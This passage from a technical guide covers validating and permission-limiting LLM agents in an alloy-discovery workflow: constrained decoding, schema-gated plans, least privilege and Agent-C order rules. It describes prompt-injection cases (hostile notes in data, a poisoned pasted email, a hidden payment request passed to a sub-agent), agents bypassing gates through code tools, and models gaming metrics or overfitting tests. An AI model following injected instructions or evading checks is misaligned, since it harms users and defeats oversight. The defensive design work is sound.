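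A made-up set of 100 calls shows how the scoring rule can reverse a conclusion.

| Decoding | Correct | Correct and readable |
|---|---|---|
| Without masking | 60 | 45 |
| With masking | 58 | 58 |

Masking lowers the score by two points if every correct answer counts, but raises it by 13 if only readable answers count. The better scoring rule for an agent depends on the surrounding software. A program that strips stray marks and retries after an error will recover many of the unreadable calls, while one that stops will lose them all.

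Parsing failures also complicate the original study. In mathematics, the parser failed on 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers, and the model's score fell from 87% to 23%. It failed on 23% of Llama-3-8B's answers, and that model's score fell by 26 points. Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. That holds for Llama's last-letter answers, of which only 0.15% failed to parse, but unreadable answers could account for most of the drop in the other two cases.

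Lee and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both attribute most of the accuracy gap between free text and JSON to what the prompt asks for. Masking lowered accuracy slightly in one study and raised it somewhat in the other. The scoring rules can explain much of this difference. Lee and colleagues also masked the visible reasoning along with the answer, a case the proof does not cover. Neither result gives a developer a reason to give up masking on a short call with closed slots, as long as the model has room to reason first.

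### Valid calls with wrong values

An unreadable call at least shows that something went wrong. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured how often enforcing a schema replaced visible failures with well-formed but wrong outputs. In three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, enforcing a schema that held only the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 62% to 100%. But accuracy fell from 20% to 11%, and the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 50% to 89%.

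These models did poorly with or without the schema, and the average doesn't show how much the effect of enforcing it varied between them. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate with enforcement because it handled JSON so badly without it. Enforcement also lowered the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 39% to 24% in a separate test.

Ray's calendar test is closer to the alloy call. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a function call with a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. All 200 calls were valid whether or not the decoder enforced the schema, but the share with the right arguments fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48% with it. Only the duration was wrong in 102 of the 104 incorrect calls under enforcement. One of these booked 180 minutes when the request was for 30. A similar error in the alloy workflow would turn 50 candidates into 80, which the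 template would accept because its range is 1 to 100.

This result is hard to reconcile with the proof. If the free calls already satisfied every rule that the decoder enforced, the mask had nothing to block, and the two scores should have been about the same. The decoder may have enforced more than the schema required, such as a fixed field order or spacing that the model would not have chosen. Ray treats the loss as a property of the whole serving system, and SmolLM2's accuracy changed when the same schema ran on a different serving program. A laboratory with a small local model can check for this loss by sending the same requests with and without enforcement and comparing the slot values.

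### Reasoning first, template second

Theory also supports letting the model write out intermediate steps before it fills the template. A language model does a limited amount of sequential computation for each token. When it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in later steps, so a longer text allows a longer calculation. A grammar that permits only a short final answer leaves no room for these intermediate results.

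*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version of this argument. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, a finite grammar with no room for reasoning restricts the model to problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. This limits what such a model can compute in principle, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy the model will lose on any particular task. Banerjee and colleagues add rules to the grammar that let the model reason before it answers. Their method scored up to 10 points higher than the alternatives on two tests of symbolic reasoning.

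Developers can make room for reasoning in several ways. The template can begin with a text field for reasoning. The model can also write freely and switch to the template partway through the same response, or it can answer in free text and a second call can fill the template. The table gives Nguyen and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-9B with masking.

| Where the model reasons | School mathematics | Tokens written | Last letters | Tokens written |
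|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text field inside the JSON | 91.9% | 184 | 88.9% | 132 |
| Free text, then JSON in the same response | 93.9% | 285 | 92.8% | 184 |
| Free text, then a second call | 92.6% | 259 | 91.6% | 167 |

The differences are small for this model, and the text field is the cheapest choice. Weaker models can need to reason outside the JSON. On the last-letter task, Llama-3-8B scored 2% when it reasoned inside the JSON and 71% with either of the other methods.

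The token counts understate what the second call uses, because they leave out the text that the second model must read. Lee and colleagues estimate that two calls use roughly twice as many tokens as one and add delay. With two calls, accuracy improved significantly over a single formatted answer in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Switching within one response avoids the extra call. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, masking the final part of the response added fewer than 15 tokens, but the method requires a decoder that can start masking partway through.

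Many current models can also reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing the visible answer. Lee and colleagues found a larger average gain from this, 9.2 points, but accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 72 comparisons, mostly on logic puzzles. The hidden reasoning did not reverse the loss in writing quality.

For the alloy call, a laboratory using a hosted model can start with hidden reasoning and a single masked call. If it uses two calls, the first should ask the agent to state in plain text which dataset, properties and validation method it would use, and why. The second call receives that text, the template and an instruction to copy the choices unchanged. Saving both outputs lets a reviewer check whether the second call altered a choice. When the user has already named every value, the agent has little to reason about, so the extra call is probably not worth making.

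### A value for "none of these"

The template needs a correct output for every request the agent may receive, including those it cannot serve. *Structured outputs create false confidence*, a post on the blog of the software vendor BoundaryML, describes a program that extracts data from receipts and is given a picture of an elephant. A model answering in free text can reply that the picture is not a receipt, but if the schema has only receipt fields, the model has to fill them in anyway.

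In the alloy workflow, the agent could turn a request for thermal conductivity into a valid search for harder alloys. Adding "none_of_these" to the property list would let the agent report that no listed property fits, but it would also permit a call for 50 candidates with no target property. A separate branch of the schema avoids this. In its single slot, the agent names the part of the request that the template cannot express: the dataset, the properties, the validation method or the number of candidates. If a user wanted 500 candidates, the agent would select the number of candidates. The branch adds only four outputs to the 6,000 possible calls, and none of the four starts a run.

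The prompt must explain when to use the branch. Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step, so an option that the model rates as very unlikely relative to the other permitted options will stay unlikely. An agent may also use the branch to decline work it could have done. Before relying on the branch, the developer should test requests that fit the template and requests that don't, and count how often the agent uses the branch when it shouldn't and fails to use it when it should.

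## Checking the whole workflow before it runs

The four-slot template launches a workflow whose steps a developer has already ordered in code, so the agent cannot connect them wrongly. Many other agents assemble the steps themselves, one tool call at a time. Checking each call on its own misses faults in the connections between calls.

Suppose a user asks for 50 alloys with long creep life and high yield strength, predicted from the laboratory's own data, with no more than 12% chromium by weight. The agent proposes this plan:

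| Step | Tool and version | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | load_dataset 1.4 | Laboratory tensile tests | Table of alloys |
| 2 | train_predictor 2.1 | Table from step 1; targets: creep life, yield strength; validation by alloy family | Predictive model |
| 3 | search_alloys 1.0 | Model from step 2; goals: creep life, yield strength; chromium at most 12%; 50 candidates | List of compositions |

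Each call fits its tool's schema, since the dataset exists, both targets are permitted properties, and 50 is within range. But the tensile-test dataset has no creep-life column. Strickland and colleagues use almost the same workflow to illustrate both this fault and the earlier one, in which the predictor is trained on the wrong property for the search.

The missing column will probably stop the run with an error message. The mismatched model can do more harm. If the search tool maximises whatever numbers the model returns, a hardness model will produce 50 hard alloys in a file labelled "creep life". Gueroudji, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ControlA*, warn that an agent's errors can spread unnoticed through a workflow and corrupt later results.

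### Making the schema the only way to run anything

Strickland and colleagues call their remedy schema-gated orchestration, which separates the authority to talk from the authority to act. The model may interpret the request, ask questions and propose any plan. The software runs a plan only if the plan names specific versions of approved tools or workflows, supplies every required parameter and passes validation as a whole. In the example, even the harmless loading step waits until the checker has accepted all three steps.

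Writing a schema for every tool does not by itself create such a gate. If the alloy agent also has a code tool, it can write and run its own training script after the checker rejects its call to train_predictor. Strickland and colleagues call a system like this "schema-described", because the schemas document the tools but the agent can act without them. In a schema-gated system, the agent cannot execute anything without passing the schema check. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its glossary, which defines a tool by its name, description and argument schema, and treats validation and versioning as additional properties. A developer can find any bypass by listing every route from the model's output to a running program.

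Gates on single tool calls are already common, and the proposal extends them to the whole plan. A developer could get some of the same protection by hiding the three steps inside one tool, as the four-slot template does, but the user could not replace one of the steps and the checker could not examine the connections between them. Strickland and colleagues keep the steps and connections visible, so a user can substitute another training method and the software can validate the altered workflow. During a session, their agent chooses workflows from a registry of approved, versioned tools and workflows. It does not build new ones, although Strickland and colleagues expect models to draft pipelines that would go through the same checks.

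The paper proposes a reference architecture but does not evaluate a deployed system. Its authors were still developing an internal testbed when they published it, so evidence about how individual checks behave has to come from other systems. Eight of the ten authors work at Intellegens, which sells a machine-learning platform called Alchemite, although the authors state that Alchemite is not the system they propose.

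### The checks in order

The checker treats the plan as a graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that uses its output. It first looks up each tool and version in the registry, because the later checks use its records of them. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) describes a system that turns a model's plan for processing tables into a Python program. The system runs seven checks and stops at the first check if a tool does not exist. For the alloy agent, the exact version matters too, since version 2.2 of the training tool might have different defaults from version 2.1.

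Next, the checker runs the usual checks on each call for missing parameters, wrong types and out-of-range values. It should also reject unknown fields, because one may be a misspelt setting that the tool would otherwise ignore. Some validators check less. Harikumar's, for example, confirms that a filter has a condition but not that the condition is a valid expression.

Default values can hide a missing decision. During development, Harikumar found that a plan could omit the sort direction, use the default and return rows in the wrong order without failing a check. He fixed this by making the direction a required parameter. In the example training tool from Strickland and colleagues, the validation method is optional and defaults to five-fold testing, so a study could run without anyone choosing how to test its predictor.

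The checker then looks for cycles. If training needed candidates from the search while the search needed the trained model, neither step could start. Software usually finds cycles by crossing off every step whose inputs are ready, treating the outputs of those steps as ready, and repeating until it can cross off no more. Any steps left are in a cycle or depend on one. A plan format can also rule out cycles by allowing each step to refer only to earlier steps, as in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026). Materials research often repeats training and measurement, but the agent can submit each round as a new plan.

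The last check follows the data from step to step. *CHATDIFY* (2026) describes a checker that traces each variable to the earlier step that produced it and compares its type with the type the next step expects. This would catch an alloy plan that passed the search tool a table instead of the model it needed. Of the 300 tasks in Harikumar's tests, 22 failed, and type checks stopped nine of those before execution. In seven of the nine, the plan passed an open database connection to a tool that expected a file path.

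Broad types would catch neither of the two alloy faults. A table without creep life is still a table, and a model of hardness is still a model. In the example schema from Strickland and colleagues, the entry for the dataset's columns is just the word "dynamic", and the trained model's identifier is an ordinary string. To catch the faults, the checker needs the dataset's actual column names and a list of the properties that the model predicts. It can then apply two rules:

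targets of step 2 ⊆ columns of the dataset in step 1

goals of step 3 ⊆ targets of step 2

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also appear on the right. The checker can test both rules before training starts, because the column names already exist and the targets are in the plan. If an extra cleaning step dropped sparsely filled columns, the first rule would also need a test at run time, because nobody would know the final columns in advance.

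Branches also need checking. Suppose a plan merges the creep tests with the literature compilation when there are fewer than 500 creep tests, then trains on the merged table. With 500 or more, no merged table exists. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) addresses this by comparing the data available on each path wherever paths rejoin. The plan must either produce a suitable table on both paths or change what the training step reads.

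### From a rejected plan to a stored record

The alloy plan fails the first rule because the tensile test data has no column for creep life. The software could return this error to the model and ask for a repaired plan, as in *SPIN* (2026). That works well when only one repair is correct, but here, as with a retried call, the model might drop creep life when it should switch datasets.

Strickland and colleagues turn validation failures into questions for the user. The alloy agent explains that the tensile tests do not record creep life and offers the laboratory creep tests or the literature compilation, which both contain the two properties. The user chooses the creep tests.

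The agent submits a revised plan with the right dataset, but the plan now lists creep life as the only training target. The search still needs yield strength, so the plan fails the second rule. Checking only the changed dataset would have missed this. The user has already asked for both properties, so this time the software can return the error to the model, which restores yield strength. The system in *CyberNeuro* (2026), which analyses brain images and clinical data, likewise sends every revised action back to the validator before execution.

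The third version passes, and the user reviews it before approving the run. A good approval screen shows where each value came from. *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) describes a collider-simulation agent that records whether important values came from the user, the model or a default. In the alloy plan, the user specified both properties, the chromium limit and the number of candidates, but the agent chose validation by alloy family, so the user should check that choice most carefully.

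After approval, the software runs the stored plan without asking the model to write it again. Otherwise, the user could approve 50 candidates and get a run with 80. The record for the completed run might look like this:

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Request | The user's original wording and answer about the dataset |
| Tools | load_dataset 1.4, train_predictor 2.1, search_alloys 1.0 |
| Connections | Table from step 1 to step 2; model from step 2 to step 3 |
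| Dataset | Laboratory creep tests, with a fingerprint of the file |
| Targets and goals | Creep life and yield strength (user) |
| Validation | Groups split by alloy family (agent) |
| Search settings | Chromium at most 12% by weight; 50 candidates (user) |
| Random seed | 17 (fixed in code) |
| Rejected plans | Missing creep-life column; missing yield-strength target |
| Approval | User's name and time |
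| Environment | Identifier of the stored software image |
| Outcome | Start and end times, errors, test scores and output files |

Most of this record already exists when the plan passes validation. The user can read the plan to see what will run, the software executes it, and a colleague can later read it to see what did run. The dataset's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, shows whether the file has since changed, even if its name is the same. The system in *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) also keeps a structured version of the research question and the reusable instructions that the agent consulted, so a researcher can trace how the question became a plan.

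Keeping the plan as data also makes comparisons easier. If the user asks to repeat the study with random groups, the software changes the validation method, checks the whole plan again and stores a second record. The two records show that only the validation method changed.

### What a valid plan leaves open

A plan can pass every check and still do something other than what the user asked. Singh and Vempati gave their agent 96 requests that should not have produced an executable workflow, such as those with contradictory instructions or incompatible simulation stages. In 57 cases, the agent dropped, reinterpreted or filled in part of the request, and the resulting workflow reached the approval stage. In 17 of those, the change affected something the user had explicitly asked for. The requests were deliberately difficult, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The agent also could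 not ask clarifying questions. The comparison runs used automatic approval, so the tests don't show how many of these errors a physicist would have noticed.

Ordinary code can restore some details of a request that the model drops or changes. Singh and Vempati's software reads explicit quantities, such as the collision energy and number of events, directly from the request and gives them precedence over the model's version. The software made corrections in 36 of 47 test cases. In the alloy workflow, similar code could compare the "50" in the request with the number in the plan and catch the error if the model had written 80. It would help much less with a request for "a few dozen candidates", because it can restore only what it can recognise reliably.

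A free-text parameter also weakens the guarantee. In 13 of Harikumar's 22 failed tasks, the plan was valid and ran without errors but gave the wrong output. The model had written its own database query to count records instead of using the tool designed for that, and the query gave the count column the wrong name. Harikumar wrote both the system and the benchmark, and the tasks suit the system's registry, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. The fault would be easy to reproduce in an alloy registry that offered both a fixed filtering tool and a free-text query.

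The gate also cannot establish that a method suits the data. Unless a developer had set a minimum number of creep tests, the alloy plan would pass with either 20 or 2,000. It would also pass with a model too simple to capture how the elements interact. Two of Singh and Vempati's collider workflows passed the software's checks and then failed because the chosen physics setup could not generate the requested process. Those failures were visible, but a poor alloy predictor can finish normally and return a plausible list.

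A repeated run may also give different results because the random seed affects how the software groups the records and trains the model. A slightly different model can reorder the 50 candidates. When Singh and Vempati repeated one simulation with another seed, the result changed from 844.3 to 841.7 picobarns, an expected statistical variation of about 0.3%. Strickland and colleagues note that full repeatability also requires fixed software versions and a stored computing environment. Even then, parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order and produce small differences, so a laboratory should decide in advance how much variation it will accept.

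### Adding scientific checks

Software can detect some scientific faults if the schema includes more information about the data. *ScienceClaw* (2026) attaches a type, shape, unit and provenance to the data that pass between steps. This would help if the alloy team combined two tables of yield strengths, one in megapascals and the other in thousands of pounds per square inch. Both columns contain ordinary numbers, but a value of 100 in the second equals about 690 in the first. With units attached, the software can convert the values or reject the plan.

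The schema should state in the field name whether a percentage is by weight or by number of atoms, for example "chromium_max_weight_percent". In an alloy of nickel and chromium, 12% chromium by weight is about 13.3% by number of atoms. If the user means a maximum of 12% by weight and the search tool applies it by number of atoms, the search will exclude some alloys that the user would accept.

Physical bounds catch other errors. The amounts in a composition cannot be negative and must add up to 100%, and a creep life cannot be negative. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) puts units and numeric ranges into the schemas for laboratory instruments, but describes the result as bounded execution, explicitly not safety. The alloy team could add a warning for candidates outside the range of compositions in the training data. Such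 an alloy may be physically possible, but the data provide little support for its predicted creep life.

A file can satisfy every formatting rule and still describe the wrong material. In *El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents wrote workflows that compared published porosity measurements with values calculated from crystal-structure files. During development, one agent found that two files had swapped contents and added a check that each file matched its article. On papers held out from development, the check blocked a similar mismatch that the other agent's workflow missed. The alloy workflow could similarly check alloy names and compositions against a trusted list.

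Other checks have to wait until part of the workflow has run. After training and before the search, the developer can test the model on alloy families left out of training. The search starts only if the model predicts their properties better than a simple rule, such as assigning every alloy the average creep life. If the agent can keep adjusting the model until it passes, it will fit the model to the test alloys, so the workflow should limit the number of attempts and record them all.

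Another test is to shuffle the creep lives among the alloys and repeat the whole training step. The model should then do no better than chance on the test records. A good score would suggest that information leaked from the test records into training, as it does when an agent resamples the data too early.

The agent's own review is a weak substitute for these tests. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 agents on 98 tasks from laboratory science and found that limited scientific self-correction was a recurring weakness. A check in code runs whether or not the agent suspects a problem. The laboratory can also make and measure a few of the 50 candidates before paying for the rest, which tests the predictor on alloys that the search selected.

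## Giving each task only the permissions it needs

The approved alloy plan uses three tools and one dataset. If those tools run under a researcher's own account, they can also reach every other dataset, folder and website that the researcher can. The task doesn't need that access, but a bug or a hidden instruction could lead the agent to use it.

Whether an agent's access is excessive depends on the user's request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines agent skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. One skill analyses a code repository, collects details of the computer it runs on and sends a report to an outside address. This is legitimate if the user asked for all three actions, but if the user wanted only a local summary of risky changes, the collecting and sending are excessive. Wu and colleagues call a sensitive action over-privileged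 if the request does not authorise it or if the task would succeed without it. By that definition, 6,590 of the 68,312 public skills they examined (about 10%) were over-privileged.

### Levels of access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agent permissions and applies least privilege at five levels. The table shows these levels for the alloy task, and each row adds a limit to those above it.

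| Level | Rule for the alloy task | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The agent sees only the loading, training and search tools | It could load any dataset in the laboratory |
| Current step | Only the loading tool works during loading | It could still load the wrong dataset |
| Arguments | The loading tool accepts only the creep tests | Private notes stored with the tests could reach the model |
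| Returned data | The model receives column names and record counts | A sub-agent with wider access could fetch the notes |
| Sub-agents | A sub-agent gets only what its subtask needs | The permitted tools could still produce a poor predictor |

Hiding tools takes the least work, but it leaves each visible tool as powerful as before. Limiting access to what the current step needs takes more work. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a design in which the plan names one tool for each step and the software creates a temporary agent with only that tool. An instruction hidden in the creep tests then could not start a search during training.

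Developers should check which tools a task gets when they don't specify any. In CrewAI, a framework for building agents, a task's tool list replaces the agent's usual list. If the developer forgets to define the task's list, the task gets every tool the agent has.

Limiting the returned data suits the alloy workflow well because the model doesn't need to read the records. The software can pass the table straight from the loading tool to the training tool, so malicious text in the notes column never enters the model's context. Kim and colleagues built a similar system, which replaces untrusted data with an identifier that the main agent can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the task requires reading the text itself, a separate agent with restricted privileges reads it.

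Kim and colleagues compared their system with an ordinary agent loop on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks that includes prompt injections. Their system scored 56% on a combined measure of useful work and resistance to attack, versus 28% for the ordinary loop. No attack succeeded against the isolated agent in these tests, but it still fell well short of completing every task.

### A permission list for the alloy task

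The user has approved a run on the laboratory creep tests. A full permission list for it might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Resource | Permission | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | load_dataset 1.4, train_predictor 2.1 and search_alloys 1.0, each only in its own step | Schema gate |
| Input data | Laboratory creep tests, read-only | Database account for this task |
| Data returned to the model | Column names, record count, test scores and the 50 candidates | Tool software |
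| Output | New files in one empty folder, up to 2 GB | File system |
| Compute | Four processor cores, 16 GB of memory, eight core-hours in total | Job scheduler |
| Network | No connections outside the laboratory | Firewall |
| Sub-agents | None | Agent software |
| Expiry | End of the run, or six hours after approval if that comes first | Credential issuer |
| Anything else | Refused | Each system above |

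The compute budget allows four cores to run at full speed for two hours. The six-hour expiry leaves time for the job to wait in a queue. Surapani and colleagues point out that a credential can outlast its task or expire partway through, so an expiry time alone is a crude limit. The software should also revoke access as soon as the run finishes.

If the laboratory uses a hosted model, "no outside network" can't apply to the program that runs the agent loop, because that program must connect to the model's provider. The loading, training and search tools need no outside connection. The firewall can treat them as separate processes and let the loop program reach only the provider's address. Any text that the tools return to the model still leaves the laboratory, which is another reason to return a record count when the agent doesn't need the records.

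The list of permissions belongs with the stored plan, so that a colleague who later finds an unexpected file can check whether the run could have created it.

### Who decides the scope

The most predictable source for each task's list of permissions is a fixed role. An administrator could define an "alloy modeller" role that may read the laboratory's three datasets, train predictors and write to a results area. The administrator reviews the role once, and the wording of a request cannot expand it. But a role must cover every task its holder might perform, so this one gives a run access to all three datasets even when it needs only one. The role's access can also grow unnoticed. Surapani and colleagues warn that a new tool or a changed tool description can widen an agent's access without any change to the agent's code, and they recommend a fresh approval for such changes.

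The user knows the purpose of the study better than an administrator does, and can say that it concerns only the creep tests. But people tire of being asked. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals may have been correct, but with a rate that high, users may not have read the prompts closely. One decision about the whole alloy list is easier to take seriously than thirty separate pop-ups. Surapani and colleagues suggest showing the user the operation, its arguments, the data involved and the sources that influenced the operation, and letting the user approve something narrower.

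Software can also derive the list of permissions from a plan, provided that the agent writes the plan before it reads untrusted data. The alloy plan names three tools and one dataset, so the agent gets permission to use only those. Hostile text in the notes column can't add a fourth step, because the agent reads it after the plan is set. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this arrangement but warn that hostile content can still pass through the planned steps. For example, an agent might summarise a doctored web page and email the summary to a company's chief executive, as planned. In the alloy study, falsified creep lives would enter the training data in the same way.

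A fixed plan also works poorly when something unexpected happens. If the creep tests have too few records, the agent needs a new plan, and by then its context may contain text from the data. The software should therefore treat the revised plan as untrusted and check it again. Human review is a limited safeguard because models can write plans that look sound but rest on a false assumption. A reviewer who approves such a plan also approves the permissions derived from it.

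A classifier is the most flexible choice. It predicts which permissions a task needs from the task description, so an unfamiliar request doesn't have to wait for an administrator. But the description can be ambiguous. In "Find creep-resistant alloys in our data", for example, "our data" could mean the creep tests or all the laboratory's data. Parkinson and colleagues note that such predictions can be too narrow or too broad.

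A task description that contains malicious instructions is a worse problem. For example, a user might paste in a collaborator's email to which somebody has added a line asking the agent to share all results with an outside partner. The classifier may then conclude that the task needs network access. Planning early doesn't help either, because the malicious line arrived with the request. Pasted material should be kept separate so that the classifier sees only the user's own words. If the request is unclear, the system should ask the user to clarify it.

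These methods work better together. If the role sets a ceiling, the final scope is

task permissions = role ceiling ∩ permissions proposed for the task,

where ∩ keeps only what appears on both sides. A plan or classifier can then narrow the role but never widen it. If the alloy modeller role has no outside network access, a poisoned description can at worst expose the other two datasets to the run. It can't send them anywhere.

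### Keeping the decision and the credentials outside the agent

Surapani and colleagues treat a tool call as a proposal that separate software must approve, because text that misled a model into making a request could also mislead its judgement of that request. They add that a model's private judgement leaves no record for an auditor to check. They also point out that training rewards a model for a measurable stand-in for what its designers wanted, and models sometimes learn to satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. A model's sense of what would help is therefore a poor guide to what the user has authorised.

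The separate software must also get its facts from a source other than the model. If a rule allows the agent to upload public data and the agent supplies the label "public", the check still depends on the agent's judgement, which it was meant to replace. The laboratory should store that label with the dataset, where the agent cannot edit it.

Credentials need the same separation. If the database password is in the model's context, the model can copy it into a report or a script. The tool software should hold the password and use it only after the call passes its checks. Surapani and colleagues also separate the credential that identifies the agent's software from the credential that permits an action. The first grants no access by itself, and the system issues the second only after checking the user, the policy and the requested call.

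Where permissions are checked affects what information the check can use. A check in the database is hard to bypass, but the database may receive only a request from "alloy-agent" to read a table, with nothing to show which study the request is for. Software close to the model has that information but is easier to bypass. Using a temporary account for each task, as in the permission list, lets the database apply the task's limits without information about the task itself.

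An agent with a general code or shell tool can bypass a narrow tool list, just as it can bypass schema checks. Even if the alloy agent's loading tool accepts only the creep tests, a Python tool can open any file its process can open. The solution is to confine the process so that it can read no data other than the creep tests and write only to the output folder.

Del Rosario and colleagues consider isolation essential for any agent that runs its own code. They recommend starting a temporary container (an isolated environment with its own files), copying the code in, running it, collecting the results and destroying the container. Docker, the most widely used container software, gives containers network access by default, so the alloy team would need to switch it off. Starting a container for every small action takes time, and they would allow a low-risk role that only reads reports to run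 without one.

### Rules about sequences and combinations

A run can cause harm even if every action in it is permitted. An agent may have good reason to read the creep tests in one run and to upload a file to a partner in another. If it does both in the same run, it may leak unpublished results, and checking each call separately will not catch this.

Parkinson and colleagues label access by three properties: contact with untrusted input, contact with sensitive data, and a channel that sends data out or changes something outside the agent. An agent may have any two in one session, but not all three. In the alloy workflow, the downloaded literature compilation is untrusted and the creep tests are sensitive, so an agent that has read both cannot upload anything. The labels stay with the session even after the agent gives up access to the data, because what it read is still in its context.

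Developers must decide which actions count as an outgoing channel. If every action that changes something counts, saving candidates to the output folder does too, so the alloy agent couldn't use both datasets and save its results. In their example, Parkinson and colleagues apply the label only to writing in public repositories. A laboratory could apply it to uploads and leave the private output folder unlabelled.

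A stricter rule forbids all outside communication after the agent reads private data, whether or not it has received untrusted input. Both rules block some legitimate work, such as publishing a cleaned table at the end of a project. The data's owner can approve a single exception, or a trusted program can prepare a safe version of the data for another session to publish. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent has to read the private data again.

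It is harder to control what an agent infers from data it is allowed to read. An agent that may read purchase records and furnace bookings might work out the composition of an alloy whose recipe it may not open. Each call is permitted, and changing the order of the calls would not help. Surapani and colleagues list limits on what an agent can learn by combining information among the main unsolved problems in agent permissions.

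### Writing and checking the rules with Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system that checks rules about the order of tool calls while the model is writing a call. It has its own small rule language. In that language, the ban on uploading after reading the creep tests could be written as:

`¬Seq(read_data(dataset = d), d == "lab_creep", send_file(to = r), True)`

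`Seq` describes a run in which one call comes some time before another, and `¬` forbids it. `True` means that the rule covers every recipient. A rule can also demand an earlier step:

`Before(search_alloys(model = m1), True, t:test_predictor(model = m2), m1 == m2 && output(t) == "passed")`

This rule permits a search only if the agent has already tested the same model and the test returned "passed". Without the condition on the output, the agent could go on to search even if the model failed the test. Rules can also depend on current facts. In a shop example from Kamath and colleagues, a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card, and the checker looks up the original method in the order database.

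Agent-C keeps a record of the calls so far. When the model finishes writing a new call, Agent-C adds it to a trial copy of the record and passes that copy and the rules to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The call goes ahead if the run could still end with every rule satisfied. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call before it runs and has the model generate another.

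With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the tool name, or to a single argument of the wrong type, and resume from there. Hosted services don't expose enough of the token probabilities for this, so Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. After a set number of failures, it records an error that the model can read at the next step.

Agent-C can block a forbidden call, but it can't make the model perform a required one. For example, suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. If the model stops with a file still open, Agent-C reports that the run ended in error.

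Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. They counted a run as useful only if the agent completed the task and followed every rule. With Agent-C, every run followed the rules.

| Model | Tasks | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Useful runs without Agent-C | Useful runs with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
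| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The system scored perfectly on following the rules largely because the software refuses any call that breaks a rule the researchers wrote down. The rise in useful runs is more informative, because a system could follow every rule by refusing everything. But part of that rise comes from the scoring, which gave an unrestricted agent no credit for completing the task if it broke a rule.

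The researchers also wrote 17 hostile tasks for each setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the attacker's goal in 29.4% of the retail runs without Agent-C and in none with it. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec, a competing system that also uses hand-written rules, had a slightly higher share of useful airline runs (38.7%) than Agent-C, but only 79.3% of its airline runs followed all the rules.

With Qwen3-32B, the checks raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds without restrictions to 480. That delay would matter little beside hours of alloy training. However, the tests included no scientific workflows, so the success rates may not carry over to them. The guarantee would also not hold if another process changed the data between the check and the call, which could easily happen in a shared laboratory database.

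A code tool defeats sequence rules the same way it defeats tool lists. A `Before` rule could prevent the leak described earlier by requiring the agent to set aside test records before it resamples the data. But if the agent does both in one Python script, Agent-C registers only a single call.

### Sub-agents and checks before deployment

An agent may give part of its work to a sub-agent, such as summarising the test scores. If the sub-agent inherits all of the agent's permissions, it can also read the creep tests and write to the output folder. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices. One message contains a hidden request for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service then makes the payment because the credential is valid.

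The read-only restriction should therefore be in the credential rather than in the message between agents. Some credentials let the holder restrict them further before passing them on. The alloy agent could give the sub-agent a version of its own credential that covers only one file of test scores and expires after ten minutes.

Agents with restricted permissions can still cause harm in combination. If one agent may read the creep tests and write to a shared folder, and another may read the folder and send email, they can leak the tests together even though neither could do so alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes looking for such pairs before deployment. The method draws an arrow from each agent that can write to a resource to every agent that can read it, and keeps the arrows whose potential impact exceeds a threshold set by the organisation. It treats direct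 messages as running both ways, because a sub-agent's result can influence its parent. An arrow shows only that influence is possible. The paper illustrates the theory with a worked example but does not test it on real systems.

*SkillScope* also works before deployment, on one skill at a time. It maps the actions in the skill's instructions and code, generates tasks that a user might request, and reruns the skill with a suspicious action removed. If the task still succeeds, the action was unnecessary. It then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only for requests that need it. In tests, this cut the number of over-privileged actions by 89%, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks.

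Checks before deployment can find problems before they do harm, but they cannot cover every request the agent will get or file it will read. A run-time check would have to catch the remaining 11% of over-privileged actions.

### Fixed scopes and scopes that can expand

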